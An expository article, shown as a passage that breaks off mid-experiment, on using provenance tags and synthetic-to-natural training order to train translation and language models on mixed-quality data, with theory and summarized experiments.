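# Provenance tags and synthetic-to-natural ordering for training on mixed-quality data

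## Mixed training data, provenance tags and training order

Provenance tags and synthetic-to-natural ordering are two techniques for training machine learning models on data of uneven quality. Both are meant to let a model learn from the poorer data without imitating it, and researchers have used them mainly in machine translation and language models. A provenance tag is a token or short string placed before a training example to indicate its source or quality. In synthetic-to-natural ordering, training starts with synthetic examples, which a model or program generated in whole or in part, and ends with natural examples, which people produced.

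### Why training sets mix good and poor data

Good data is usually scarce. In machine translation, the scarce data is bitext, pairs of sentences in two languages that are human translations of each other. In *Improving Neural Machine Translation Models with Monolingual Data*, Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) had 4.2 million English-German pairs, but 160 million German sentences with no English counterpart.

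Language models learn largely from web pages of varying quality. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, give the example of pages about Tim Cook as head of Apple, which range from a meme ("Tim doesn't cook anymore") to a plain biography. Ordinary training treats both the same way. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million pages and estimated that AI had generated or edited text on about 24% of crawlable pages in August 2026. The share was 11.6% on the most central sites in the web's link network and 27.5% on the least central. These pages carry no label, so the estimate depends on detectors whose error rates differ by language and type of site. Some researchers fear that such text will lead to model collapse, in which models trained repeatedly on model output lose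 quality and variety.

Developers also add synthetic text on purpose. Arcee AI trained Trinity Large, an open-weight language model, on 17 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026), the data effort behind the model included more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens.

A developer with lower-quality data can discard it, mix it in unmarked, tag it, or choose when in training to use it. Discarding is common. The 2026 report *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* describes a model whose web data came already sorted into quality tiers. The developers trained for several epochs (passes through the data) on the highest tier and the synthetic tiers, and for zero on the large medium-quality pools. Synthetic data is therefore not always treated as worse, since here the developers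 kept machine-rephrased text and dropped ordinary web text of medium quality.

Discarding poor examples also discards the information they contain. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) argue in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* that filtering out all undesirable text severely handicaps a model's capabilities, at a time when high-quality text is already scarce. Mixing the poor examples in unmarked, as Sennrich and colleagues did with their synthetic sentence pairs, keeps the information, but the model may also learn the faults. Marking is meant to avoid that risk by telling the model which examples are which, and scheduling by controlling when it sees them. Trinity Large was trained with scheduling, using a data mixture that shifted towards higher quality as training went on.

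A developer can also have a model rewrite the poor text. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) tests whether rephrasing can turn noisy web pages into useful training text, and whether the training mix still needs original web text. The rewritten text is itself synthetic, so the developer still has to decide how to use it in training.

### Tokens, tags and the loss

A language model learns by predicting the next token. It reads the tokens so far and assigns every entry in a fixed vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole text x₁, x₂, …, xₙ is then a product:

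p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss, which is the sum of −log p over the tokens in the text, where p is the probability the model assigned to each token. A token assigned probability 0.5 adds about 0.7 to the loss, and one assigned 0.01 adds about 4.6. Training on clumsy text therefore makes the model assign higher probability to clumsy continuations.

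*CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019) adds a tag c by replacing each factor p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) with p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, c), so every prediction can depend on the tag. The model can then learn different distributions for text with and without the tag. It uses the same weights for both, so what it learns about their common features carries over from one to the other.

The tag is often a reserved token, a vocabulary entry that ordinary text never produces. Kobus, Crego and Senellart (2016), in *Domain Control for Neural Machine Translation*, chose tags that did not overlap with any real word of the source language. A reserved token has no meaning at first. Training adjusts its vector, as it does for any other token, and the token comes to represent whatever the examples tagged with it share. Adding the token does not change the model's architecture. Some tags are ordinary strings instead,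 such as a web address.

Many developers mask the tag, meaning that they leave it out of the loss, so the model reads the tag but is not trained to predict it. Gao and colleagues computed the loss on document tokens only, because including the tag led to slightly worse task performance in their early experiments. Another reason for masking is that a model that learns to predict tags may also generate them, and may then continue in the style they call for. Korbak and colleagues put a "good" or "bad" token before every sentence or line of code and included these tokens in the loss, so they had to block them during generation.

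The problem rarely comes up in translation. A translation model reads a source sentence and produces a target sentence, and the loss covers only the target, so it excludes any tag on the source side. The survey *Domain Adaptation and Multi-Domain Adaptation for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) describes one deliberate exception, in which researchers put a subject-area tag on the target side, so the model had to predict the subject from the source sentence before translating it.

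### Synthetic input and synthetic output

Researchers first tagged synthetic data in back-translation, where, unusually, the machine-made half of each example is the input. Suppose we want a system that translates English into German, and a German newspaper contains the sentence "Erziehe das Kind, liebe das Kind." No English version exists, so back-translation produces one as follows.

1. Train a reverse model, German to English, on the available bitext.
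2. Run it on the German sentence. It returns "Raise the child, love the child."
3. Pair the two, with the machine's English as the source and the newspaper's German as the target.
4. Train the English-to-German model on a mixture of bitext and millions of such pairs.

The final model learns to translate from machine-generated English into German written by people. *Understanding Back-Translation at Scale* (2018) describes the target side as "genuine text written by humans", so the reverse model's mistakes affect only the source side. Sennrich and colleagues gained 2.8 to 3.4 points on BLEU, a standard translation score, by adding such pairs without marking them as synthetic. Even a flawed source sentence is more useful than none. Pairing the German sentences with an empty placeholder gained only 0.4 to 0.5 points for a single model, and with too many placeholders the network stopped depending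 on the source sentence.

Forward translation, the reverse of back-translation, starts from a human English sentence and uses a machine's German translation as the target, so the machine's errors are in the text that the model learns to produce. Bogoychev and Sennrich (2019), in *Domain, Translationese and Noise in Synthetic Data for Neural Machine Translation*, compared the two methods for French to English and had four native English speakers rate the output from 1 to 5. On sentences originally written in French, fluency averaged 4.05 with back-translation, 3.87 with no synthetic data and 3.60 with forward translation. Forward translation also lost more quality when a weaker system had produced the data.

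Machine-written documents resemble forward translation in this respect, because a language model has no separate source and target and learns to predict every token of a document. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) uses a prompt for rewriting any web page as an article in Wikipedia-style English. A model trained on the resulting articles learns to write similar ones, including the rewriting model's mistakes.

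| Type of example | What the model reads | What the model learns to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Bitext | Human text | Human translation |
| Back-translation | Machine translation | Human text |
| Forward translation | Human text | Machine translation |
| Machine-written document | Machine text so far | The next token of machine text |

Evidence from one row does not necessarily apply to another. In *Tagged Back-Translation*, Caswell, Chelba and Grangier (2019) also tried their tag on forward translation, and it made no substantial difference.

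### What a tagged example looks like

Tagged back-translation adds a single token to each synthetic source sentence. This is the example that Caswell and colleagues print, first plain and then tagged:

```
Raise the child, love the child.
<BT> Raise the child, love the child.
```

The German target is the same in both cases, and natural pairs get no tag. Another method, noised back-translation, instead drops, blanks or shuffles words in the synthetic sentence, which gives "Raise child love child, the." Caswell and colleagues suspected that this noise helped mainly by marking the sentence as synthetic, as a crude tag would.

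Most people who use a trained model type no tag, which is called untagged inference. This works under the scheme above because the natural sentences in training had no tag either. Other schemes need an extra step. Korbak and colleagues tagged all their data, good and bad, and supplied the "good" token at the start of generation. Gao and colleagues put a web address before each document for the first 90% of training, a method called metadata conditioning, and used plain text for the last 10%, a stage they call the cooldown. In any of these schemes, behaviour that belongs to the tagged data can still appear when the tag is absent, which is called leakage.

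Later work applied tags to machine-written documents. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to teach a chat model a false fact, such as that cakes bake at 450 °F. They generated 40,000 documents consistent with the falsehood, put a masked tag before each one and added 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without the tag and the web pages, the model mentioned the fact too often when answering unrelated questions.

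### Tags for origin, quality and topic

An origin tag records where an example came from, such as a back-translation system or a particular website. It doesn't rate the example's quality, so the model has to learn from the data what the origin implies. Adding the tag takes no extra work if developers generated the text themselves or kept its web address. A quality tag does require each example to be assessed. Korbak and colleagues used an automatic classifier to score each sentence for toxicity, among other things, and chose the tag by whether the score was above or below a threshold. A topic tag names the subject, such as medicine or tourism, and implies nothing about quality.

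One example can carry several tags. In *Multi-Domain Adaptation in Neural Machine Translation Through Multidimensional Tagging*, Stergiadis, Kumar and colleagues (2021) at the travel company Booking.com tagged each source sentence as synthetic or genuine, and also as a review, a message or a property description. A single web address can convey several kinds of information, because it indicates the text's origin and often gives clues to its topic and reliability.

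Researchers used tags for other purposes before applying them to synthetic data. In 2016 Johnson, Schuster and colleagues, in *Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System*, put a token for the desired language before the source sentence, so that "Hello, how are you?" with a Spanish token was translated as "Hola, ¿cómo estás?" In the same year Kobus and colleagues marked sentences by subject area. Both groups drew on an earlier system in which a token set the politeness of a translation. Kobus and colleagues also showed that a label can strongly affect a model's output. In a variant that attached the label to every word, translating information technology texts under the wrong label lowered the score by 10 to 14 BLEU points. In 2019 Keskar and colleagues applied the idea to a general language model, with "control codes" for sources such as Wikipedia, books and product reviews.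 Given the opening "A knife", their model produced "A knife is a tool and this one does the job well" under the code for reviews and a frightening scene under the code for horror.

### Training order

Ordering by origin sorts training examples by who or what made them, while curriculum learning sorts them from easy to hard. The two orders can coincide, because machine translations tend to be simpler than human ones and to follow the word order of the original more closely. They can also differ, because a program can generate sequences much harder to predict than a newspaper sentence, and a synthetic-first schedule would still put those sequences at the start.

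Order matters because the most recent training strongly influences what a model does. Fine-tuning, the continued training of an existing model on new and usually smaller data, depends on this. Sennrich and colleagues took a system trained on news and other general text and fine-tuned it on 200,000 sentence pairs from TED talks, which raised its score on TED talks from 25.5 to 28.4 BLEU. The drawback is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training abruptly wipes out what a model learned before. Johnson and colleagues kept all their language pairs mixed together throughout training partly to prevent it. In synthetic-to-natural ordering, the last stage needs to erase the quirks of the synthetic data but keep the useful knowledge, and the schedule alone doesn't guarantee this.

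Adding a synthetic stage also adds training, which can improve a model regardless of the data. A compute-matched comparison controls for this by giving every method the same total computation.

### BLEU and perplexity

BLEU scores a machine translation from 0 to 100 by its word overlap with a human reference translation. The score is sensitive to details of text processing, and one system from Caswell and colleagues scored 33.4 under their own procedure and 39.2 under another group's. It also depends on whether people translated the source side of the test set or the reference side. Translated text has a simpler, more regular style known as translationese. Bogoychev and Sennrich found that back-translation raised BLEU when the test input was translationese and usually lowered it when the input was original French, but their human raters found the back-translation system more fluent on both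 kinds of input.

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts a text. It is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a perplexity of 13 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 13 tokens. A lower perplexity means better predictions, but not necessarily better answers. Gao and colleagues trained two models that had perplexities of 12.9 and 13.3 but the same average score on ten tasks.

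## Why a tag or an ordering should help, in theory

### What a model learns from unmarked data

Let x be an input, y an output and s the source of an example, either synthetic or natural. A model that never sees s can only learn an average over the sources:

p(y | x) = Σₛ p(y | x, s) · p(s | x)

The term p(y | x, s) is the distribution of outputs y for input x in source s, and p(s | x) is the probability that an example with input x came from s. A model trained with tags learns p(y | x, s) directly. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the formula with a training set from Wikipedia and Reddit. A few Reddit-like sentences in the context make Reddit a more likely source, which shifts an ordinary model's predictions toward Reddit text. A model given the source as a separate input does not have to infer it.

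Suppose that 80% of the examples of some question are synthetic and give answer A with probability 0.7. The other 20% are natural and give A with probability 0.2. All remaining answers are B. The unmarked model learns

0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.60

because the loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals the frequency in the training data. It therefore answers A three times as often as people do. On natural examples its average loss is 0.84, when 0.50 is achievable. If every synthetic example carries a tag, the model can learn 0.7 for tagged inputs and keep 0.2 for untagged ones.

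A tag adds little when the input already reveals the source. If an input has only a 0.1 chance of being synthetic, the unmarked model predicts 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.25, and its loss on natural examples is within 0.01 of the minimum. Earlier text in a document can also reveal the source. If one source answers a series of such questions in a document, the odds start at 4 to 1 in favour of synthetic, and each answer B multiplies them by 0.3/0.8. After four Bs, the chance that the document is synthetic is about 7%, and the unmarked model gives the next A a probability of 0.24. Tags should therefore help most at the start of a text and on short inputs.

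Castillo and colleagues prove a general version. Without a tag, the lowest possible average loss is the entropy H(Y | C), the uncertainty about the continuation Y given the context C. With a tag F, it is H(Y | C, F). The difference is the conditional mutual information I(Y; F | C), which is zero exactly when the tag provides no information about the continuation beyond what the context provides. In the 80:20 example, the tag lowers the minimum from 0.67 to 0.59. The proof assumes very little about the data, but a real network trained on limited data may not reach this minimum.

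The gain also disappears if the model has to guess the tag at inference, since a guess based on the context adds no information. Tagged back-translation avoids this because a missing tag means natural data. In metadata conditioning, both good and bad pages carry a web address, so a missing address does not indicate either kind. Without an address, the model's prediction is again a weighted sum, over possible addresses.

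Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* that training with metadata makes a model better at predicting text given the metadata but worse at inferring the metadata from the text. They use this to explain poor results on short prompts in artificial grammars. Gao and colleagues write that they have no mechanistic understanding of why metadata helps.

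### What the two sources share

The mixture formula explains how a tag can keep synthetic faults out of natural predictions, but not why the synthetic data is worth keeping. If a model learned two entirely separate distributions, discarding the synthetic examples would leave its natural predictions unchanged, so any benefit from those examples has to come from something the two sources share.

Linear regression is the simplest case. Let s be 1 for synthetic examples and 0 for natural ones, and fit

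y = w·x + b + d·s

Suppose natural data follows y = 2x + 1, and synthetic data has a constant bias of 3, so it follows y = 2x + 4. The model is y = wx + b + ds, where the tag s is 1 for synthetic data and 0 for natural data. Without the ds term, a fit to a mixture of 80% synthetic and 20% natural data gets the slope right if both sources cover similar inputs, but its intercept is 3.4 instead of 1. With the ds term, the fit is w = 2, b = 1 and d = 3, so setting s to 0 at inference removes the bias.

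Both sources still help to estimate the slope w. With 100 natural and 400 synthetic examples, equally noisy and equally spread out, the standard error of the slope is less than half what it would be with the natural examples alone. The tag can also keep the bias from distorting the slope estimate. If the synthetic inputs average 2 units higher than the natural ones, and each group has a standard deviation of 1, an untagged fit attributes part of the bias to x and estimates a slope of about 2.6.

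The tag term can move the synthetic line up or down but cannot tilt it, so it cannot absorb an error in the synthetic slope. If synthetic data follows y = 3x + 1, the fitted slope for both sources is 2.8, much closer to the synthetic value than to the natural one. Adding a term, e·s·x, would absorb this error too, but then only the 100 natural examples would determine the natural slope. A more flexible tag absorbs more kinds of error, but the two sources then share fewer parameters.

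The tag in a neural network is more flexible than d because its vector feeds into the later layers and can change how the model responds to the rest of the input. A network could use the tag to keep the two sources completely separate, which wastes the synthetic data, or mostly ignore it, which produces leakage. We cannot predict from regression where between these extremes training will end up.

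A tag should work if the synthetic examples are right about something that the natural examples leave uncertain, and if their errors are regular enough for the model to associate with the tag. The input must not already reveal the source. Natural data must also have the same format in training that inputs have at inference, which is usually one without a tag.

### Formal results on labelled sources

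Chen, Owen and Shi (2013) studied a closely related problem in *Data enriched linear regression*. They had a small, expensive sample of good data and a large sample that may be biased. Their motivating case came from Google, which had a panel of paid consumers selected by probability sampling and a potentially much larger opt-in panel. Their model has coefficients β for the small sample and β + γ for the large one. The constant bias above is the case in which only the intercept part of γ is nonzero.

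Their method estimates β and γ together and penalizes large γ with strength λ. At λ = 0 it fits the two samples separately, and as λ grows it approaches simple pooling. They proved that with at least 5 coefficients and 10 error degrees of freedom (roughly, 10 more good observations than coefficients), using only the small sample is inadmissible, however large the bias. That is, some other estimator is at least as accurate on average for all true coefficients, and more accurate for some.

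The guarantee assumes a linear model with normally distributed errors, and the improvement becomes negligible when the bias is large. In simulations with four or fewer coefficients and a large bias, using the small sample alone worked better. The guarantee also applies to an estimator that uses the data to decide how much to borrow from the large sample. Tagging does not include this control, so the theorem does not show that adding tagged poor data is always safe.

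Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory for Conditional Generative Modeling on Multiple Data Sources*, analysed generative models that receive a source label, including models that predict text token by token. They compared one model trained on K labelled sources with K separate models, and bounded the error of each. The ratio of the two bounds is

√(1 − ((K − 1)/K) · β_sim)

where β_sim runs from 0 for sources with nothing in common to 1 for identical ones. In their simplest example, each source is a normal distribution whose mean has some entries that all sources share and some of its own, and β_sim is the shared fraction. For two sources that share 90% of their entries, the joint model's bound is about 26% lower. With only two sources the reduction can never exceed 29%.

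These bounds assume that every label is correct, that the shared part is exactly the same in all sources, that the model family contains the true distributions, and that training finds the best fit. The error is an average over sources, weighted by how common each one is, so in a mixture that is 80% synthetic it mostly reflects accuracy on synthetic data. Wang and colleagues did not analyse a single model trained on the same mixture without labels, so their comparison with separate models does not show how much the label itself contributes.

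### Why natural data should come last

Ordering relies on the path of training. Take a single weight θ, and suppose that synthetic data favours the value 1 and natural data the value 0. With a quadratic loss of ½θ² on natural data, the slope of the loss is θ, and each training step subtracts a fraction η of it:

θ ← θ − η·θ = (1 − η)·θ

The fraction η is the learning rate. At η = 0.1, each step on natural data removes a tenth of the remaining synthetic offset, so thirty steps leave about 4% of it (0.9³⁰). Shuffling together 80% synthetic and 20% natural data would instead pull θ towards 0.8. Training on natural data first and then taking thirty steps on synthetic data would leave θ at about 0.96.

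A real model has many weights, and natural data constrains some directions (combinations of weights) more tightly than others. If λ is now the curvature of the loss in a given direction, each step multiplies the offset in that direction by 1 − ηλ. With λ = 0.1, 74% of the offset remains after thirty steps. If λ = 0, natural data has no influence in that direction, so the synthetic value never changes.

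In this way, ordering can correct the faults of synthetic data and still keep what the model learned from it. However, the calculation is the same for errors as for useful knowledge. If a synthetic corpus consistently mistranslates a rare word that never occurs in the natural data, the last stage will probably not correct it.

*How Should LLMs Consume High-Quality Data?* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming any bias. In its model, poor data has the same correct answers as good data but more random noise. The final error is the sum of a term that falls with training time and a term for accumulated noise. Recent noise counts most because fewer later steps remain to average it out. With a constant learning rate and batch size (the number of examples per step), the best schedule puts all the cleaner data at the end. If the batch size instead grows in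 a particular way during training, the placement of the cleaner data can stop mattering.

The proof covers linear regression on fixed features, with each example used once. It may also not apply to synthetic data, because synthetic text is often more regular than human text. If synthetic text is biased but less noisy, ordering the data by noise alone would put it last, and the case for ending on natural data would have to rest on the bias.

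### The effect of a falling learning rate

Each training step uses a small batch, so its update includes some random error. At a constant learning rate, this error keeps the weights fluctuating around their best values. Developers usually lower the rate towards the end of training to reduce these fluctuations, but this also reduces the effect of the natural data if it comes last.

If the learning rate falls linearly from 0.1 to zero during the thirty natural steps, about 20% of the synthetic offset in θ remains instead of 4%. If it falls over the whole 150-step run, the rate is only 0.02 when the natural stage starts, and about 73% of the offset remains.

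*How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining* (2025) describes the learning rate as an implicit weight on each training sample and gives a two-parameter model in which the conflict between learning rate decay and curriculum ordering is provable. The data points lie at evenly spaced distances from the correct value of one parameter, with the best points closest, and add random noise to the other.

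In this model, shuffled training keeps an error that does not shrink as the number of points M grows, whatever the learning-rate schedule. Sorting the points from worst to best does not help if the rate decays over the last 10% of steps. With a much shorter decay, or with a constant rate and an average of the last weights, the error of sorted training falls roughly in proportion to M^(−2/3). The error therefore shrinks with M only if the points are sorted and the steps stay large enough late in training.

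*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) proves a theorem in which the best time to use target data depends on the learning rate schedule. The theorem covers a limited supply of target data, which a developer can spread over training or save for the end, and a larger supply of general data. Some directions matter to both kinds of data and others to only one. At a constant learning rate, saving all the target data for the end is optimal. It stops being optimal if the rate falls linearly by more than about 37% of its initial value and the target data is a small enough share of the total. Under further assumptions, the best schedule then starts with general data, mixes in a rising share of target data and ends on target data alone.

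The theorem assumes that the two kinds of data agree on the best weights and differ only in which directions in weight space they give information about. It therefore applies to using scarce data efficiently, and much less to removing bias introduced by synthetic data. When the sources disagree, moving natural data earlier has a further disadvantage, because later training steps on synthetic data partly undo its effect.

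A second theorem in the same work shows that if the developer keeps all the target data for the end, the learning rate should start to fall only after that data has entered training. This holds for long runs with a small share of target data, and learning-rate experiments on language models support it. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) proposes a more empirical method, which is to measure the finished model's loss on the data from each point in training and put the good data where the loss is lowest. This point can come well before the end of training, depending on the learning-rate schedule.

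### What the last stage erases

The quadratic example treats each direction separately, but one weight in a network usually affects many behaviours. Suppose the correct values of two weights are θ₁ = −1 and θ₂ = 1, and that synthetic training has set both to 1, so only θ₁ is wrong. Natural examples constrain only the sum of the weights, which should be 0. Training on them lowers both weights equally and stops at (0, 0). This reduces the error in θ₁ from 2 to 1 but introduces an error of 1 in θ₂, which was correct. This is a small case of catastrophic forgetting. Keeping some synthetic examples in the last stage would help hold θ₂ in place, but would also pull θ₁ back towards its wrong value.

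The last stage can also be too long if natural data is scarce. Return to the single weight θ, with a correct value of 0 and a synthetic value of 1, and suppose that the best fit to the small natural sample misses the correct value by 0.5 on average (a variance of 0.25). If a fraction r of the synthetic offset remains, the expected squared error is

r² + 0.25·(1 − r)²

The error is lowest, at 0.20, when r = 0.2, which takes about 15 steps. It rises to 0.23 after 30 steps and approaches 0.25 if training keeps repeating the same natural examples indefinitely. Stopping early acts much like the penalty in data enriched regression, since both give an estimate between the ones obtained by fitting each sample separately.

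### Provable benefits of curricula

Besides supplying a starting point, early synthetic data may make the later material easier to learn, as curriculum theory suggests. The clearest result is in *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs* (2023), where the task is to decide whether a hidden subset of the input bits contains an odd number of 1s. Some inputs are sparse, with few 1s, and others are dense, with about as many 1s as 0s.

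Sparse inputs reveal which bits are in the hidden subset. If the subset contains three bits, and each is 1 with probability 0.05, the answer is "odd" about 90% of the time when a given one of them is 1 and about 10% when it is 0. With dense inputs both figures are 50%, so no single bit helps predict the answer. The theorem shows that a network trained first on sparse inputs and then on the whole mixture needs fewer steps than one trained on the shuffled mixture throughout.

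This is the best theoretical support for starting with simple, program-generated sequences. It does not extend to biased translations, because every label in the parity task is correct. The proof also relies on simplifications such as training the network one layer at a time, although the accompanying experiments showed a benefit in a wider range of settings.

Results for simpler models are more modest. In *Theory of Curriculum Learning, with Convex Loss Functions*, Weinshall and Amir (2018) proved that linear regression and one kind of linear classifier converge faster when trained on easier examples, where an example's difficulty is how badly the best possible model fits it. Faster convergence is useful mainly when training time is short. This agrees with the experiments in *When Do Curricula Work?*, in which Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020) tested thousands of orderings. They found only marginal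 gains on standard benchmarks, but real gains when training time was limited or the data was noisy.

In other theoretical work, a curriculum helps only under certain conditions. In one setting of *An Analytical Theory of Curriculum Learning in Teacher-Student Networks* (2021), ordering did not help under standard training, but it did once the training objective included a term that carried information over from the earlier stage. The quadratic example has a similar limitation, because the model retains what it learned from synthetic data only in directions that natural data does not constrain or that training on natural data has not yet corrected.

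*On the Statistical Benefits of Curriculum Learning* (Xu and Tewari, 2021) studies a learner that must find a good order for related regression tasks by itself. Without useful structure among the tasks, this can be fundamentally harder than learning with the best order supplied. Sorting by origin avoids the search, but no theorem here shows that synthetic-first is the best order.

### Where tags and ordering should differ

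Tags and ordering work differently, so they should succeed and fail under different conditions. These predictions follow from the models above.

| Condition | Tagged synthetic data, shuffled with natural data | Synthetic data first, natural data last |
|---|---|---|
| The input already reveals the source | Little or no gain | A gain is still possible, because the last steps fit natural data |
| The synthetic slope is wrong | The error remains if the tag acts as a constant shift | Natural data corrects it, given enough steps |
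| The learning rate falls almost to zero | Both sources lose influence equally | Natural data loses the most influence |
| A user adds the synthetic tag at inference | Synthetic behaviour returns | There is no tag to add |
| The developer assigns tags at random | The benefit disappears | Not applicable |

The fourth and fifth rows directly test the explanation for tags. If a tag works by separating the sources, adding it at inference should bring back the synthetic style. A randomly assigned tag carries no information about the output, so it should not help. If random tags helped as much as accurate ones, the benefit would have to come from something else, such as a disturbance to the input that makes training more robust.

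Mistakes about origin should harm both methods. In the 80:20 example, if a tenth of the synthetic examples are mistaken for natural ones, they make up 29% of the untagged data, and the tagged model answers A with probability 0.34 instead of 0.2. Ordering has the same problem if those examples end up in the last stage. Theorems on model collapse concern a more extreme case, in which nothing distinguishes synthetic text from natural text.

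The two methods can also work together. In the example with two weights, synthetic data in the last stage protected θ₂ but pulled θ₁ the wrong way. If those examples carry a tag, the model can attribute the disagreement over θ₁ to the tag and still use the examples to keep θ₂ correct. For this to work, the model must either have trained on tagged examples during the synthetic stage or see enough of them in the last stage to learn what the tag means.

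## Experiments on artificial data where the truth is known

Researchers who generate their own training text know where every example came from and which continuations are correct. They can add a provenance tag, hold everything else fixed and measure what changes.

### Tags that reveal a grammar

Higuchi and colleagues generated sentences from artificial grammars. Each sentence starts as a single symbol. At each of five levels, rules replace every symbol with two or three new ones, and the symbols left after the fifth level are the words. Each level uses one of two rule sets, chosen at random, which gives 2⁵ = 32 possible grammars. The choice of rule sets can tightly constrain the text. In a small two-level version, one pair of rule sets produces only the sentences 0001, 00101, 11101 and 111101.

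Five tag positions preceded each sentence, one per level, and the token in each could reveal which rule set that level used. The researchers trained 12-layer language models with tags that revealed 0, 1, 3 or 5 levels, and put a blank token in the remaining positions. Half of the training sentences carried tags. The other half had five blanks, as did the test prompts, so every model had been trained on the format used at inference.

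Without tags at test time, the four models had nearly the same loss, even at individual positions. On the first word, the loss was 0.9224 for all of them, and at position 50 it ranged from 0.7479 to 0.7484. Supplying the tags at test time lowered the loss substantially for the models trained on them.

The models differed sharply when they had to write. Higuchi and colleagues gave each one the opening words of a sentence, let it finish, and used a parser to check whether the rules allowed the result. This is the share of grammatical sentences:

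| Levels revealed in training | 1-word prompt | 5 words | 10 words | 25 words | 50 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.82 |

On five-word prompts, accuracy fell from 0.81 without tags to 0.07 with three levels revealed and 0.00 with all five. It recovered by 10 to 25 words. On longer prompts, revealing three levels added only 0.02 to 0.06, and revealing all five brought no clear gain at any length. The parser pooled both rule sets at every level, so it accepted sentences that mixed them. The sentences it rejected were therefore wrong under all 32 grammars.

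To test whether the models had identified the grammar, the researchers froze them and trained linear classifiers to predict the rule sets from the models' internal activations. After five words, the classifiers performed at about chance on the models trained with three or five levels of tags, and clearly better on the model trained without tags. By 50 to 100 words, the difference had largely disappeared.

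Higuchi and colleagues attribute this to the two skills that untagged prediction requires, which are predicting text under each grammar and inferring from the prompt which grammar applies. Training on tagged sentences gives the model practice in the first skill but not the second. Long prompts make the second skill easy, so the model's better knowledge of each grammar can then improve its predictions. They advise against tags that reveal more than a model could infer from a typical prompt.

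This account fits the probing results, but the loss remains puzzling. Two models that assign nearly the same probabilities to every next word should write equally good sentences if they sample from those probabilities. Always choosing the most likely word could turn tiny differences in probability into complete failures, which would be consistent with scores of exactly zero. If that happened here, the collapse at five words exaggerates how much the tagged models had lost.

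The result also applies more to metadata conditioning than to tagged back-translation, where the absence of a tag already identifies natural data.

### Storing facts among junk

*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) measured how many facts a model stores, whereas grammatical accuracy measures whether it has learned rules. The researchers invented people with six attributes, such as a birth date, a university and an employer, and wrote biographies from sentence templates. Nearly all the attributes were random, so a model could not guess them and the researchers could count the stored information in bits. GPT-2-style models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and at least 1 bit per parameter when each appeared 100 times.

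The researchers then mixed the useful biographies with junk, which made up seven eighths of the training tokens. The junk was biographies of 100 million other invented people, too many for the models to learn much about any of them. The models still saw each useful fact 100 times, so training took eight times as long, yet they stored as little as a twentieth of what they had stored without junk.

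Putting one special token at the start of every useful biography recovered much of the loss. The table compares each condition with a baseline of 100 exposures and no junk.

| Training data | Exposures of useful facts | Useful knowledge stored |
|---|---|---|
| No junk | 100 | 1 |
| Junk about 100 million people | 100 | about 1/20 |
| Junk about 100 million people | 300 | about 1/3 |
| Junk about 100 million people | 1,000 | about 3/4 |
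| The same junk, token on useful text | 100 | about 1/2 |
| The same junk, token on useful text | 300 | about 1 |
| Junk about only 1,000 people | 100 | 1 |

The model learned more from 300 exposures with the token than from 1,000 without it. It had to learn that the token meant "useful" from the data alone, where tagged people kept reappearing and the others did not.

According to the theory, these are good conditions for a tag because useful and junk biographies use the same templates, so the text gives few clues to its source. The token marks the good data, the reverse of tagged back-translation. Allen-Zhu and Li report that tagging the junk instead also works, but they consider it impractical because junk on the web comes from so many sites. That objection is weaker for synthetic data, which a developer can tag while generating it.

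Two features of the experiment limit how far its results apply to synthetic text. In describing the junk runs, the researchers do not state whether the token was present when they measured storage, so the figures may not apply to untagged inference. The harm also depended heavily on the type of junk. Junk that repeatedly described the same 1,000 people did no harm, so a tag had nothing to repair. Machine-written text that restates common knowledge may be closer to this repetitive junk than to an endless supply of random facts.

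### Tags with a record of reliability

In the junk experiments, the untagged text was useless but not false. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) studied whether using a tag on true or false statements changes how much a model later learns from new text with the same tag.

The researchers gave each of 4,000 famous people a random alias. A definition linked an alias to a name, as in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "qwerty" is the tag and "xyz" the alias. Separate examples paired questions about the aliases with answers, such as "Queen" for what xyz did. Each person had six questions, on gender, birth, death, region, occupation and nationality. They then trained Pythia-2.8B, an open language model with 2.8 billion parameters, in two stages.

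1. The first stage included definitions of 1,000 people under one tag, with answers that matched the definitions. Another 1,000 people had definitions under a second tag, with answers that contradicted them.
2. The second stage used new people and contained only definitions, with no questions. About 320 people had definitions under the reliable tag, 320 under the unreliable tag and 320 under a tag the model had never seen. All of these definitions were true.

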